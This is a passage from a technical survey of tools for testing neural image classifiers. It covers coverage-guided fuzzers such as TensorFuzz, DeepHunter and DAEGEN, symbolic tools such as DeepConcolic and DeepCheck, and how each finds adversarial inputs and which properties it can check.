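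This is a good reason to build such a tool, and it fits the complaint of Gilmer and colleagues that small norms leave out realistic failures. But a difference-inducing input is still not equivalent to an adversarial example. Disagreement proves that at least one network is wrong only if the image still has one right answer, and a rectangle that erases the left side of an 8 may leave something that people would call a 3, or nothing readable. Pei and colleagues used a majority vote among the networks to determine which was wrong. When they retrained digit classifiers on 100 images labelled this way, accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. That suggests most of the votes were right, though the test is indirect.

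DeepXplore also misses inputs on which all the networks make the same mistake, even though this is a serious fault. Pei and colleagues consider such shared mistakes unlikely when different people have built and trained the networks independently. Research on attacks gives some reason to doubt this. Goodfellow and colleagues report that networks with different designs, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

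Foretellix, a verification company, raised a related objection in its blog post *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017). It argued that competing manufacturers may not share their networks, and that differential testing helps with a rare event such as a tsunami only if at least one developer has thought of it. The DeepXplore researchers replied that this is a real limitation. They wrote that one could test a single network by extending adversarial testing to realistic changes such as lighting, but that the main obstacle would be the lack of labels for the changed images.

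## How do fuzzers search, and when does random mutation fail?

Most fuzzers do without gradients and mutate their inputs at random. The method comes from ordinary software testing, where fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer have found many serious bugs. For a neural network, the usual loop is:

1. Choose an input from a queue, which at first holds only the seeds.
2. Mutate it.
3. Run the network on the mutant and record the output and the activations (the values that the neurons compute).
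4. Apply the oracle, and save the mutant if it counts as an error.
5. If the mutant produced new behaviour inside the network, add it to the queue.

The queue distinguishes a fuzzer from plain random search. A mutant that joins the queue can be mutated further, so small changes add up.

In ordinary software, an input usually produces new behaviour by making the program take a branch that no earlier input took. A neural network runs much the same code whatever the input, as Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz*, so a fuzzer has to look for new activations instead.

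### TensorFuzz: novelty as distance

TensorFuzz stores the activations of every input in its queue, often only the logits or the layer before them. For each mutant, it looks up the nearest stored activations, using a fast approximate method. If the Euclidean distance from the mutant's activations to these exceeds a threshold, the mutant joins the queue. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the queue holds inputs with logits (2, 0) and (0, 2). A mutant with logits (1.8, 0.3) is 0.36 from the nearer one, so TensorFuzz drops it. A mutant with logits (1, 1) is 1.41 from both, so it joins the queue.

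The tool is more likely to mutate inputs that were added recently. The probability of choosing an input added at time t is proportional to eᵗ, so if one input is added per unit of time, the newest is chosen about 63 per cent of the time and the one before it 23 per cent. The tool mutates an input by adding white noise and clipping the result to the legal pixel range. Users can cap the L-infinity distance from the original seed. They also write the oracle, which can be any condition on the network's outputs.

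Odena and Goodfellow tried this on an MNIST classifier with a deliberately unsafe loss function, looking for inputs that make the computation return "not a number". TensorFuzz found one in each of ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples. They then rounded a second classifier's 32-bit numbers to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images, but TensorFuzz found difference-inducing inputs for 70 per cent of the seeds it tried, within an L-infinity distance of 0.4 (wider than the usual MNIST budget of 0.3). Random search found no new ones with the same number of mutations. A later version by Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019), also called *TensorFuzz*, adds uses such as exposing broken loss functions in popular code repositories, which again have little to do with adversarial examples.

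### Why random noise weakens as inputs grow

For the linear score that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain FGSM, the advantage of a gradient-sign step over random noise grows with the number of inputs. With d inputs, weights of size w and a budget of ε, the gradient-sign step shifts the score by εwd. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a variance of ε²/3 for each input, and the variances add up across inputs, so the score shifts by a random amount with standard deviation εw√(d/3).

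The ratio of the two is d/√(d/3) = √(3d).

| Number of inputs | Example | Gradient-sign step, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A small network reading five sensors | 3.9 |
| 784 | An MNIST digit | 48.5 |
| 3,072 | A CIFAR-10 picture | 96 |
| 30,000 | A 100 × 100 colour picture | 300 |
| 150,528 | A 224 × 224 colour photograph | 672 |

Suppose that changing the class takes half the shift that the gradient-sign step can produce. With five inputs, about one noise sample in 40 produces a large enough shift. With 784, the chance is below one in 10⁴², too low for any feasible amount of computing time. Noise still works if the seed lies very close to the boundary between two classes. About one sample in 740 produces a shift of at least three standard deviations, but three standard deviations is only 6 per cent of the gradient-sign shift on an MNIST digit, and 1 per cent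 with 30,000 inputs. Moving each pixel by exactly ε in a random direction is only a little better, lowering the ratio of the gradient-sign shift to a typical random shift to √d.

These figures indicate only the trend, because they assume a linear score with weights of equal size. If the weights differ in size, the ratio becomes √3 times their L1 norm divided by their L2 norm, which is much smaller when a few pixels carry most of the weight. Deep networks are also nonlinear, so the gradient changes from one input to another, and an input can be misclassified into any of several wrong classes.

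Feedback can recover a good part of the loss. Say that one small random step moves the score by a standard deviation of one unit. After 100 steps with no selection, the score has typically moved about 10 units, in either direction. A tool that keeps only the steps that raise the score keeps about 50 of them, worth 0.8 units each on average, and moves about 40 units the right way. (A distance budget still limits the total.)

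Coverage is a weaker guide than this because it doesn't measure the score. TensorFuzz may add a mutant to its queue even when the network has become *more* confident of the correct class, as long as no earlier input produced similar logits. Mutations therefore accumulate, but they don't consistently move the input towards a misclassification.

### DeepHunter: changing whole images

Random mutation doesn't have to change each pixel separately. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) used eight image transformations. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move the picture (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). All except noise have only a few parameters and change all the pixels in a coordinated way, so the √(3d) calculation doesn't apply to them. However, such a search covers only a few kinds of change and can't find errors that need a precise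 pattern of pixels.

DeepHunter keeps its queue in batches of images. It favours batches it has seldom mutated, and within a batch it gives more mutations to images that have changed little so far. A whole batch of mutants joins the queue if it raises coverage. Users can choose among six coverage criteria, including neuron coverage. Others count how many sections of each neuron's normal range have been reached, count values outside that range, or record which neurons in a layer are the most or least active.

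To keep images recognisable, DeepHunter moves an image at most once in any chain of successive mutations. It can change pixel values repeatedly, within limits set by α and β. If fewer than a fraction α of the pixels have changed, each may change by any amount. Otherwise, every change must stay below β × 255 grey levels. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, for example, 78 pixels of an MNIST digit may go from black to white, or all 784 may change by up to 50 levels.

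The rule measures these changes from a reference image, which starts as the seed. When DeepHunter moves the picture, the moved seed becomes the new reference, and the full limits apply again to later changes. Xie and colleagues reset the reference because comparing pixels makes sense only if they correspond. Resetting it also allows the final image to lie well outside the limits around the original seed.

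Requiring new coverage can stall the search. Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 network, guided by neuron coverage. After 24 batches it found no new coverage, so it added no more mutants to the queue. Every later mutant was a single transformation away from an image already in the queue, and the run found no errors. With each of the other five criteria, DeepHunter found between 6,100 and 7,900 error-triggering inputs on the same network.

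Neuron coverage did best on LeNet-4, a much smaller digit classifier. *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* ran DeepHunter on it for 2,000 iterations of about 0.24 seconds each, and found 2,096 errors with neuron coverage and 390 with no coverage guidance. Switching to TensorFuzz's preference for recent inputs reduced the count to 680. Which input the fuzzer chooses to mutate therefore seems to matter about as much as having a queue, though these are counts of mutants, and many may descend from the same seed.

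### DeepSmartFuzzer: planning the mutations

*DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) replaced the random choice of mutation with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs. It divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid and treats the search as a game between two players. One picks a region, and the other picks whether to change its contrast, brightness or blur. The reward is how much the changed images would increase the test set's coverage.

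The tree records the average reward v of each choice and the number of times n that the search has tried it. At each branch, the search takes the choice with the highest value of

v + C · √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the branch and C sets how much to favour choices with few trials. Suppose that C is 0.5, that one region has an average reward of 0.4 after ten trials, and that another has 0.3 after two. The formula gives 0.65 for the former and 0.86 for the latter, so the search explores the less familiar region. A game ends when the images have moved too far from the originals, under the limits that DeepHunter uses.

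DeepSmartFuzzer searches at most eight levels deep, or four pairs of region and change, with up to 25 trials at each level. That makes about 200 trials per batch, compared with some 530,000 possible sequences if each change has only one setting. This kind of planning depends on getting some reward early. On LeNet-1 with neuron coverage, none of DeepSmartFuzzer, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter found an input that increased coverage. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward, their method is much like random search.

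DeepSmartFuzzer searches only for coverage, so it has no oracle during the search. Demir and colleagues checked the generated inputs for errors afterwards and found that between 6 and 18 per cent of those for LeNet-1 were adversarial, depending on the coverage criterion.

The comparison by Demir and colleagues also shows how slow fuzzing can be. Each tool had two hours to produce about 1,000 inputs that increased coverage, and they extended this limit to as much as 24 hours for tools that were making progress. They did not extend it for TensorFuzz because it generates inputs one by one and "could practically take days to reach 1000 inputs for some cases". On their CIFAR-10 network with neuron coverage, TensorFuzz produced about seven inputs in two hours. At that rate, 1,000 would take more than eleven days. It did reach the target on LeNet-1 with the criterion that splits each neuron's range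 into sections.

This count includes only inputs that increased coverage, so it doesn't measure TensorFuzz's raw speed. TensorFuzz runs its mutants through the network in batches. Demir and colleagues raised the threshold for TensorFuzz's coverage measure because almost every small mutation counted as new under the original setting. They had to use their own version of DeepHunter.

### DAEGEN: one pixel at a time

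DAEGEN, the black-box tool of Matos Júnior and colleagues, keeps only one current image for each seed and uses no coverage. It takes two networks trained for the same task and climbs towards disagreement between them. At each step it picks a pixel at random, gives it a random value from 0 to 255, and queries both networks. The new image replaces the current one only if it has a higher score on

Ω(x, x′) = |f₁(x′) − f₂(x′)| − c · ‖x′ − x‖₂,

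where f₁ and f₂ are the outputs of the two networks and c sets the price of moving away from the seed x.

For example, suppose c is 0.1 and the current image has an output difference of 0.30 at a distance of 1.0, for a score of 0.20. A new pixel value that raises the difference to 0.38 and the distance to 1.5 scores 0.23, so DAEGEN keeps it. If the next value raises them to 0.42 and 2.0, the score is 0.22 and DAEGEN goes back.

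The search selects mutations by the quantity it is meant to change, so mutating single random pixels can work even on large images. On ImageNet photographs, DAEGEN used about 950 queries per seed on average, out of a limit of 10,000. On MNIST, it took 0.4 seconds per seed, while DeepXplore and DLFuzz took between 5 and 7 seconds.

Matos Júnior and colleagues state the problem with a limit on distance, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, but their algorithm never checks it. The algorithm only subtracts the distance penalty, so distance has no effect when c = 0. The average L2 distance on MNIST was 6.7, about the same as turning 45 pixels from black to white if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Their formula for a successful result is also odd, because it compares the first network's class for the seed with the second network's class for the changed image. If both networks switched to the same wrong class, the formula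 would hold even though their outputs matched.

### Batch fuzzing: many specifications at once

Graphics processors can run many inputs together in nearly the same time as one. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (June 2026) rebuilds the whole fuzzing loop to take advantage of this. The loop works on specifications, each of which contains a seed, its label, and a lower and upper bound for every pixel. For an L-infinity budget of ε, the bounds are the seed's pixel values minus and plus ε.

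The tool stacks B specifications for the same network into three tensors, each a table with one row per specification and one column per pixel. One table holds the current inputs and the other two hold the bounds. The tool then adds a layer before the network and another after it, neither of which has parameters to learn. The first moves any pixel outside its bounds to the nearest bound, and the second compares each row's predicted class with its label. A single pass therefore enforces the budget, classifies B mutants and applies the oracle.

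Each round of fuzzing works as follows:

1. Draw B inputs from the queue, with probability proportional to a priority score called energy.
2. Pick one kind of mutation for the whole batch: gradient steps with probability 0.5, Gaussian noise with probability 0.3, or a half-step up or down at random in every pixel with probability 0.2.
3. Mutate all B inputs and move them back within their bounds.
4. Run the batch and record which neurons exceed an activation threshold of 0.1.
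5. Save every mutant whose predicted class differs from its label.
6. Return a mutant to the queue if it activated a new neuron or changed class. New coverage earns 10 points of energy and a wrong class earns 100.

The gradient steps are FGSM or PGD from a random starting point, so on average half the rounds are ordinary gradient attacks. The results therefore can't show how well random mutation works by itself.

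The step size is set by the widths of the allowed pixel ranges and a scale factor s between 0 and 1. In the isotropic version, every pixel gets the same step, s times the average width of the ranges. In the anisotropic version, each pixel's step is s times the width of its own range. For example, if two pixels have ranges of width 0.2 and 0.02, and s = 0.1, the isotropic step is 0.011 for both, which is more than half of the narrow range and about a twentieth of the wide one. The anisotropic steps are 0.02 and 0.002, a tenth of each pixel's range.

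The factor also grows each time the tool selects the same seed again. After n earlier selections it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ⁺¹, where s is the starting value, so a factor of 0.1 rises to 0.19 on the second selection, 0.27 on the third and 0.69 on the eleventh. The search therefore starts with small steps and tries larger ones on seeds it has used often.

Scaling keeps the tool from wasting effort on steps that are far too small or that mostly end up at a bound. But it doesn't give the noise a direction, so it can't remove the disadvantage that grows with the number of inputs. The measured benefit is mixed. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, using a separate step for each pixel found 38 per cent more violations than a shared step when s started at 0.05, but 16 per cent fewer when s started at 0.3.

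Batching brought a much larger gain in speed. On TinyImageNet, with 199 specifications in a batch, throughput rose about 40 times, from 10.9 to 430.7 mutants a second. On traffic signs, with lighter networks and batches of 14 or 15, it rose about five times, from 79.6 to 417.9. The slower figures come from a fuzzer that processes one input at a time, built for the paper as a stand-in for DeepHunter. The comparison leaves out TensorFuzz, whose code hasn't been maintained since 2019 and can't read the same specifications. The 40-fold gain is therefore over one stand-in and doesn't show a lead over any published fuzzer.

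Speed alone can't explain why the batch tool found more violations than the stand-in. At 430.7 mutants a second, the batch tool generates about 25,800 mutants in a 60-second run on TinyImageNet, and the paper reports 25,274 violations, or 98 per cent of the mutants. The stand-in spent 60 seconds on each of the 199 specifications and generated about 130,000 mutants in total, but found only 16,890 violations.

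The shared queue is a likely reason. A misclassified mutant gets a lot of energy, and most of its own mutants will probably be misclassified too, so the batch tool can spend nearly all its time on the seeds that are easiest to break. The stand-in had to spend a full minute on every seed, however robust. It also used a fixed step of 0.01, whereas both batch versions scaled their steps.

### Which tools keep to a budget?

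| Tool | Distance limit | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFuzz | Optional L-infinity limit around the seed | Any condition that the user writes |
| DeepHunter | Mixed L0 and L-infinity rule around a reference image that can move | Any change from the class predicted for the seed |
| DeepSmartFuzzer | DeepHunter's limits | Nothing during the search; a check afterwards |
| DAEGEN | None; a penalty for distance | Disagreement between two networks |
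| Batch fuzzer | Always, by projection around the original seed | A class that differs from the seed's label |

Only the batch fuzzer enforces a budget in every run. It keeps a copy of each original seed and measures changes from it, so a long chain of mutations can't exceed the budget. Its pixel values are legal only if the specification sets legal bounds, and the tester still has to remove misclassified seeds. TensorFuzz can meet the standard definition if the user turns on the distance limit, starts from correctly classified seeds and sets a change of class as the condition. DeepSmartFuzzer never moves the picture, so the limits it borrows apply around the seed, though they allow a few pixels to change by any amount.

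DeepHunter accepts any change of class after a transformation. Xie and colleagues started from correctly classified seeds, but a seed's label may no longer apply if the range of a transformation is too wide. For example, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9.

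## Why do symbolic testing tools stop working on large networks?

Random mutation rarely finds a precise pattern of changes in a large image, so symbolic tools calculate the pattern. They treat some or all of the pixel values as unknowns, express the network's computation as equations and inequalities, and pass these to a solver, a general program that looks for values satisfying all of them. Any solution gives the tool an input that produces exactly the required behaviour. This worked on networks with a few hundred neurons but became slow or impossible on larger ones, for several reasons. The published network sizes and running times date from 2018 to 2022 and describe these particular tools, so they don't establish what today's solvers can handle.

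### Activation patterns

Most symbolic tools rely on the ReLU, the most popular activation function. A ReLU neuron computes u, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs v = u if u is at least 0 (the neuron is on) or v = 0 otherwise (the neuron is off). The activation pattern of a network input is the list of which neurons are on for that input and which are off.

Once the pattern of on and off neurons is fixed, each neuron either passes on its sum unchanged or outputs zero, so the network is linear. For example, a network might have inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons with sums u₁ = x₁ − x₂ and u₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and outputs v₁ and v₂, and one output score, 2v₁ − v₂. The score is x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 when both neurons are on, 1 − x₁ − x₂ when only the second is on, and 0 when both are off.

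All the inputs that share a pattern therefore satisfy a set of linear constraints. Each u equals its weighted sum, each "on" neuron has u ≥ 0 and v = u, and each "off" neuron has u < 0 and v = 0. A linear program minimises a linear quantity under constraints like these and can be solved in polynomial time. It can minimise the L-infinity distance from a seed x by minimising t subject to −t ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ t for every pixel i.

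### DeepConcolic's loop

DeepConcolic, the tool of Sun and colleagues, starts from one or more inputs and a list of coverage requirements. For neuron coverage, there is one requirement per hidden neuron, that some test turns it on. The tool then works as follows:

1. Run the network on every test and cross off the requirements that are met.
2. For each remaining neuron, find the test that gives it the highest u. Pick the neuron that came closest to switching on, together with that test, t.
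3. Take the activation pattern of t, keep the state of every neuron in the earlier layers, and flip the chosen neuron.
4. Solve a linear program for the input t′ that is nearest to t and has this new pattern.
5. Add t′ to the tests if it lies within a set distance of a reference input. Otherwise go back to step 2, and give up on the requirement once the search has cost too much.
6. When every requirement is met or abandoned, apply the robustness oracle to the whole set of tests.

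The ranking in step 2 rescales neuron values because they are much larger in some layers than in others. For example, a neuron at −2 in a layer whose values go down to −100 is relatively closer to switching on than a neuron at −1 in a layer whose values go down to −10.

Suppose the seed for the small network above is (0.2, 0.6). Then u₁ = −0.4 and u₂ = −0.2, so both neurons are off. The ranking picks u₂ first, and the nearest input that switches it on is (0.3, 0.7), at distance 0.1. To switch on u₁ from the seed, we raise x₁ and lower x₂ until they are equal at (0.4, 0.4), at distance 0.2. Sun and colleagues count a neuron with u = 0 as on, so these two inputs raise neuron coverage from zero to 100 per cent. But both ReLU outputs are still zero on all three inputs, so the label can't change.

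The solver stops at the switching point because that is the nearest solution. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a guide to DeepConcolic and related tools, counts a neuron as activated only if its output is positive. This makes little difference here, since a margin of 0.01 moves the solution for u₁ to (0.405, 0.395) and raises the score from 0 to 0.02. In a real network, other neurons are already on and their outputs change as the input moves, so the class may change too. The linear program doesn't require a class change, so any adversarial examples are a by-product.

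The tool keeps its new tests because the solver can sometimes turn on a deeper neuron from one of them but not from the seed. A second-layer neuron, u₃ = v₁ + v₂ − 0.1, is an example. While both first-layer neurons are off, as they are at the seed, u₃ is −0.1 for every input, so the linear program has no solution from there. At (0.4, 0.4), u₁ counts as on, so u₃ becomes x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 and the solver finds (0.45, 0.35), which is 0.05 from its parent but 0.25 from the seed. All three earlier tests give u₃ the same value, so the ranking cannot identify the seed as a useless starting point.

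### What the 2018 experiments found

Sun and colleagues tested DeepConcolic on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using a 24-core machine and a 12-hour timeout, and averaged the coverage results over at least ten runs. When they compared it with DeepXplore, they started each tool from one randomly chosen image. They had DeepXplore compare two of its default networks with their own.

| Tool and setting | Neuron coverage, MNIST | Neuron coverage, CIFAR-10 |
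|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L-infinity | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, occlusion | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, blackout | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic reached higher coverage in every case, though on CIFAR-10 its L-infinity version was less than two points ahead of DeepXplore's blackout mode. DeepXplore finished in seconds, so the comparison doesn't show which tool covers more in equal time. Using a single seed also favors DeepConcolic, since DeepXplore normally works through a large set.

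The share of tests that were adversarial depended heavily on the coverage criterion. Besides neuron coverage, Sun and colleagues used sign-sign coverage and neuron boundary coverage. For a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, sign-sign coverage requires two inputs that put both neurons in different states but leave every other neuron in the first neuron's layer in the same state. Neuron boundary coverage requires tests that push a neuron's value outside set bounds.

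| Adversarial share of tests | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | – | – |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

Sun and colleagues left out sign-sign coverage under L0 because the search required too much computation. Even for the results they reported, they started the sign-sign and boundary runs from 1,000 images and tested only some of the neurons. On MNIST, the closest adversarial example from sign-sign coverage was at distance 0.12, compared with 1/255 from neuron coverage.

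Sun, Huang and colleagues report much higher shares of adversarial examples for the same criterion in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They used linear programs to test ten small, fully connected MNIST networks and reached sign-sign coverage of 87 to 100 per cent. Between 5.8 and 18.9 per cent of the test pairs were adversarial. The networks and the denominator both differ from those of 2018, so the gap between 0.02 and 5.8 per cent is weak evidence about the solver.

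DeepConcolic can also search for a pair of nearby inputs on which the network's output changes a lot relative to the distance between them. For one MNIST image, the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23, while DeepConcolic found a pair with a ratio of 10.38. For this search, it used a step-by-step method without derivatives or a linear program.

### Where the cost comes from

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. The smallest of the ten MNIST networks had 152 hidden neurons, so it could have up to about 6 × 10⁴⁵ patterns. Many of these may never occur, but no tool could check the rest one by one. Coverage criteria replace them with far fewer requirements, only 152 for neuron coverage. But the tool then examines only a handful of patterns near each seed and may miss an adversarial example that lies in another. A verifier can't limit its search this way,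 because it has to account for every pattern that occurs within the perturbation budget.

Each linear program also grows with the network, because it has to describe every layer up to the target neuron. Sun, Huang and colleagues measured this using CPLEX, a commercial solver, on a laptop. For the largest of their MNIST networks, with 378 neurons in five hidden layers, the average times were:

| Layers of the neuron pair | Variables | Constraints | Seconds per call |
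|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 and 2 | 862 | 3,290 | 0.49 |
| Hidden 2 and 3 | 917 | 3,400 | 0.71 |
| Hidden 3 and 4 | 991 | 3,548 | 0.75 |
| Hidden 4 and 5 | 1,089 | 3,744 | 0.82 |
| Hidden 5 and output | 1,164 | 3,894 | 0.94 |

The counts fit a rule of one variable and two constraints per neuron, plus one variable and four constraints per pixel. With a few hundred neurons, the linear program takes little computation to solve. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, have far more neurons because each filter produces a value at every position in the image. The medium-sized network in the tutorial by Berthier and colleagues classifies small pictures of clothes. Its first convolutional layer has only 320 weights but feeds 21,632 ReLU neurons (26 × 26 × 32). Linear programs for sign-sign coverage on this network typically had more than 100,000 constraints.

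A symbolic tool's running time depends on both the number of solver calls and the time each one takes. In one of the tutorial's examples, DeepConcolic made ten calls for neuron coverage in the first ReLU layer, which together took up to 15 minutes with a free solver. Coverage rose from 37.49 to 37.84 per cent, a gain of 75 neurons, and none of the ten new images was adversarial. Covering the other 13,447 neurons at that pace could take about 45 hours, and probably longer, because the tool tries the easiest neurons first. A faster solver would help, but these figures cover only one layer of a network that is small for image recognition.

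Sign-sign coverage needs many more calls because it has a requirement for every pair of connected neurons in neighbouring layers. The 378-neuron network has about 23,600 such pairs, including those that involve the output layer. At the measured speeds, one call for each pair would take a little under five hours. Sun, Huang and colleagues got comparable results using only the ten strongest connections into each neuron, which cuts the calls to about 3,100. On the clothing network, even with CPLEX, ten rounds aimed at sign-sign coverage produced three new tests, no adversarial examples and 0.003 per cent coverage.

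Linear programming can't handle every norm. L-infinity is easy to express with linear constraints, and so is L1 with an extra variable for each pixel. L2 involves squares, and L0 counts changed pixels, which linear constraints over continuous variables can't do. DeepConcolic uses a separate optimisation method for L0, and its speed depends on the coverage requirement. It was too slow for sign-sign coverage in 2018, but in the tutorial it made 100 attempts at neuron coverage on the clothing network in under a minute, far quicker than the linear programming method on the same task. Those attempts produced 92 tests, four of them adversarial.

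The method doesn't work on layers with tanh or sigmoid activation functions because these functions are smooth curves, and fixing which neurons are "on" doesn't make them linear. It can handle max-pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of values, by also fixing which value is largest. DeepConcolic's structural criteria apply only to layers with ReLU outputs.

Sun, Huang and colleagues used linear programs only for the fully connected MNIST networks. To handle larger networks, they replaced the solver with a gradient search, which they used for CIFAR-10 and for VGG16, a large ImageNet classifier. They could still apply the coverage criterion to VGG16, where they tested 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of neuron groups. Between 10.5 and 14.6 per cent of the resulting tests were adversarial, depending on the size of the groups.

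### Solving for one or two pixels

A tool can shrink the problem by keeping most of the image fixed. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) does this with a tool called DeepCheck. Symbolic execution, a program analysis method, runs a program with unknowns in place of some inputs and collects the conditions under which the program takes a given path. DeepCheck translates a ReLU network into an ordinary program in which every neuron becomes an "if" statement, so each path through the program corresponds to an activation pattern.

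For a one-pixel attack, DeepCheck treats one pixel as unknown and keeps the rest of the image fixed. It then uses Z3, a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, to look for a pixel value that changes the predicted class without changing the activation pattern. Unlike DeepConcolic, DeepCheck searches for the class change directly.

With a single unknown p, every neuron's sum has the form a + bp, so each condition only sets an upper or lower limit on p. If the activation pattern holds for p up to 0.7 and another class takes the lead at 0.6, any value between 0.6 and 0.7 is an attack. If the other class takes the lead only at 0.8, DeepCheck finds nothing, although the pixel may still be open to attack under a different pattern. The mathematics is easy, but Gopinath and colleagues report that even formulas with one unknown can be hard for a solver to handle because they are so long.

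An MNIST image has 784 pixels and 306,936 pairs of pixels, so the number of solver calls matters here too. DeepCheck first ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the score of the predicted class, using the coefficients of the linear formula for the image's own pattern. Gopinath and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a 3 and a network with only ten neurons per layer. Only one pixel allowed a one-pixel attack. It ranked 21st, while a scan from the top left corner reached it on the 346th attempt. The 39 highest-ranked pixels form 741 pairs, and 93 of these allowed a two-pixel attack. For nine of the ten digits, DeepCheck found a two-pixel attack among the four highest-ranked pixels, which form only six pairs. The tool also appears in a 2019 conference paper, *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks*, by Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues.

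*NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) translates a network into Java and runs it in Symbolic PathFinder, an existing symbolic execution tool for Java programs. With one unknown pixel in an MNIST image of an 8, it took 54 seconds to find a pixel value (218 on the 0 to 255 scale) that made the network classify the image as a 9.

Running the network inside the analyser takes much of the time. Classifying 100 images with a CIFAR-10 network of 890,000 weights took 0.1 seconds in Keras, an ordinary machine learning library, and 1,908 seconds in NeuroSPF. Without NeuroSPF's faster way of loading the weights, Symbolic PathFinder didn't finish within an hour. Usman and colleagues point out that these times don't measure how well symbolic analysis scales, which depends on the number of unknowns and paths. They write that making every pixel unknown "will likely not scale".

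### Changing the weights first

In *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching*, Khan, Madhukar and Sharma (2022) keep every pixel variable but avoid encoding the whole network in one formula. A patch is a small change to a network's weights that makes the network produce a desired output on a given input. If the patch changes only the weights between the input and the first hidden layer, a change to the input can often have the same effect, because the later layers depend only on the values in that hidden layer.

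Solving for a first-layer patch directly would mean encoding all the later layers at once, which is the cost that Khan and colleagues want to avoid. Their tool, AIGENT, starts in the middle:

1. Run the seed through the network up to a middle layer, so that the values there are plain numbers. Solve for a small change to the next set of weights that makes the network give the wrong class.
2. Record the values that the patched weights produce. Restore the original weights, discard all the later layers, and make the recorded values the new goal.
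3. Repeat on the shortened network until the patch is in the first layer.
4. Solve for an input that produces the same first-layer values with the original weights, without changing any pixel by more than δ.

Each patch needs constraints only for the part of the remaining network that comes after it. A network with ten hidden layers needs about four patches, because each one cuts the remaining network roughly in half. (The printed pseudocode rounds the halfway point up, which would leave it stuck on a network of three layers. The worked example rounds down.)

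That example has two inputs, i₁ and i₂, and two neurons in each hidden layer. The first hidden layer computes a = i₁ + i₂ and b = −i₁ + 2i₂, and the second computes c = 2a + 3b and d = a + b. A ReLU follows each of these four sums. The output scores are 2c − 8d for class 1 and −4c + 5d for class 2.

At the seed (0.5, 0.5), the scores are −5 and −6.5, so the network predicts class 1. The first patch changes the weights of the second hidden layer so that c = 0.25 and d = 0.125, which gives scores of −0.5 and −0.375 and changes the prediction to class 2. The second patch changes the first-layer weights so that a = 0.125 and b = 0, which give the same c and d with the original second-layer weights. Finally, AIGENT solves i₁ + i₂ = 0.125 and −i₁ + 2i₂ = 0 to get the adversarial input (1/12, 1/24).

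This adversarial input is 0.458 from the seed in L-infinity distance, but a much closer one exists. The network predicts class 2 whenever i₂ is less than two-thirds of i₁, so any input just past (0.6, 0.4) is adversarial, at a distance of about 0.1. All the hidden neurons are on there, as they are at the seed, so a single linear program for the seed's activation pattern would have found it. With δ = 0.3, the last step of the example would fail even though adversarial examples exist well within that limit. The patches are chosen to keep the weight changes small, but a small weight change doesn't guarantee a small input change. Khan and colleagues leave finding the closest adversarial example to future work.

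Activation patterns also limit AIGENT. It fixes each neuron as on or off according to the seed, and it can fail if no adversarial example has that pattern. Trying every pattern would take an exponential number of runs. Khan and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed states with linear approximations of the ReLUs, calculated in advance for each class. This cut the average time per image from 1.7 to 1.5 seconds on MNIST, from 12.0 to 10.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 35 to 31 on ImageNet.

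The ImageNet experiment used larger images, but Khan and colleagues describe all their networks as fully connected, with 5 to 10 hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each. The largest such network would have 500 hidden neurons, less than a fortieth of the number in the first ReLU layer of the clothing network. The researchers say the method extends to convolutional networks by patching the first fully connected layer and translating the change back to the input, but their experiments don't test this at the scale of a network like VGG16.

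## Which properties can each tool check?

A tool that is fast enough for a network is still no use if it can't express the requirement its user cares about. Local robustness suits an image classifier, but an engineer testing a drone may want to know whether it ever turns sharply when nothing is in its way, a requirement that doesn't involve a seed, label or class.

### Kinds of property

A property consists of a condition A on the input and a condition B on the output. A network N has the property if, for every input x,

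A(x) implies B(N(x)).

A violation is an input that meets A but whose output fails B. For local robustness, A is "x lies within ε of the seed" and B is "the class is the same as the seed's". Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish robustness from two other families, and any of them can cover either a small region or the whole input domain. Besides local robustness, the main kinds are:

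- **Global robustness.** All inputs in the whole domain get the same class. Taken literally, only a network that puts everything in one class would pass. A more useful version requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class, though even this fails wherever two classes meet, unless it exempts inputs near the boundary.
- **Reachability.** Inputs from a given region must produce output values within given limits. For example, a network that controls a car's speed should never request more than the car can physically do. This works for networks that output numbers instead of classes.
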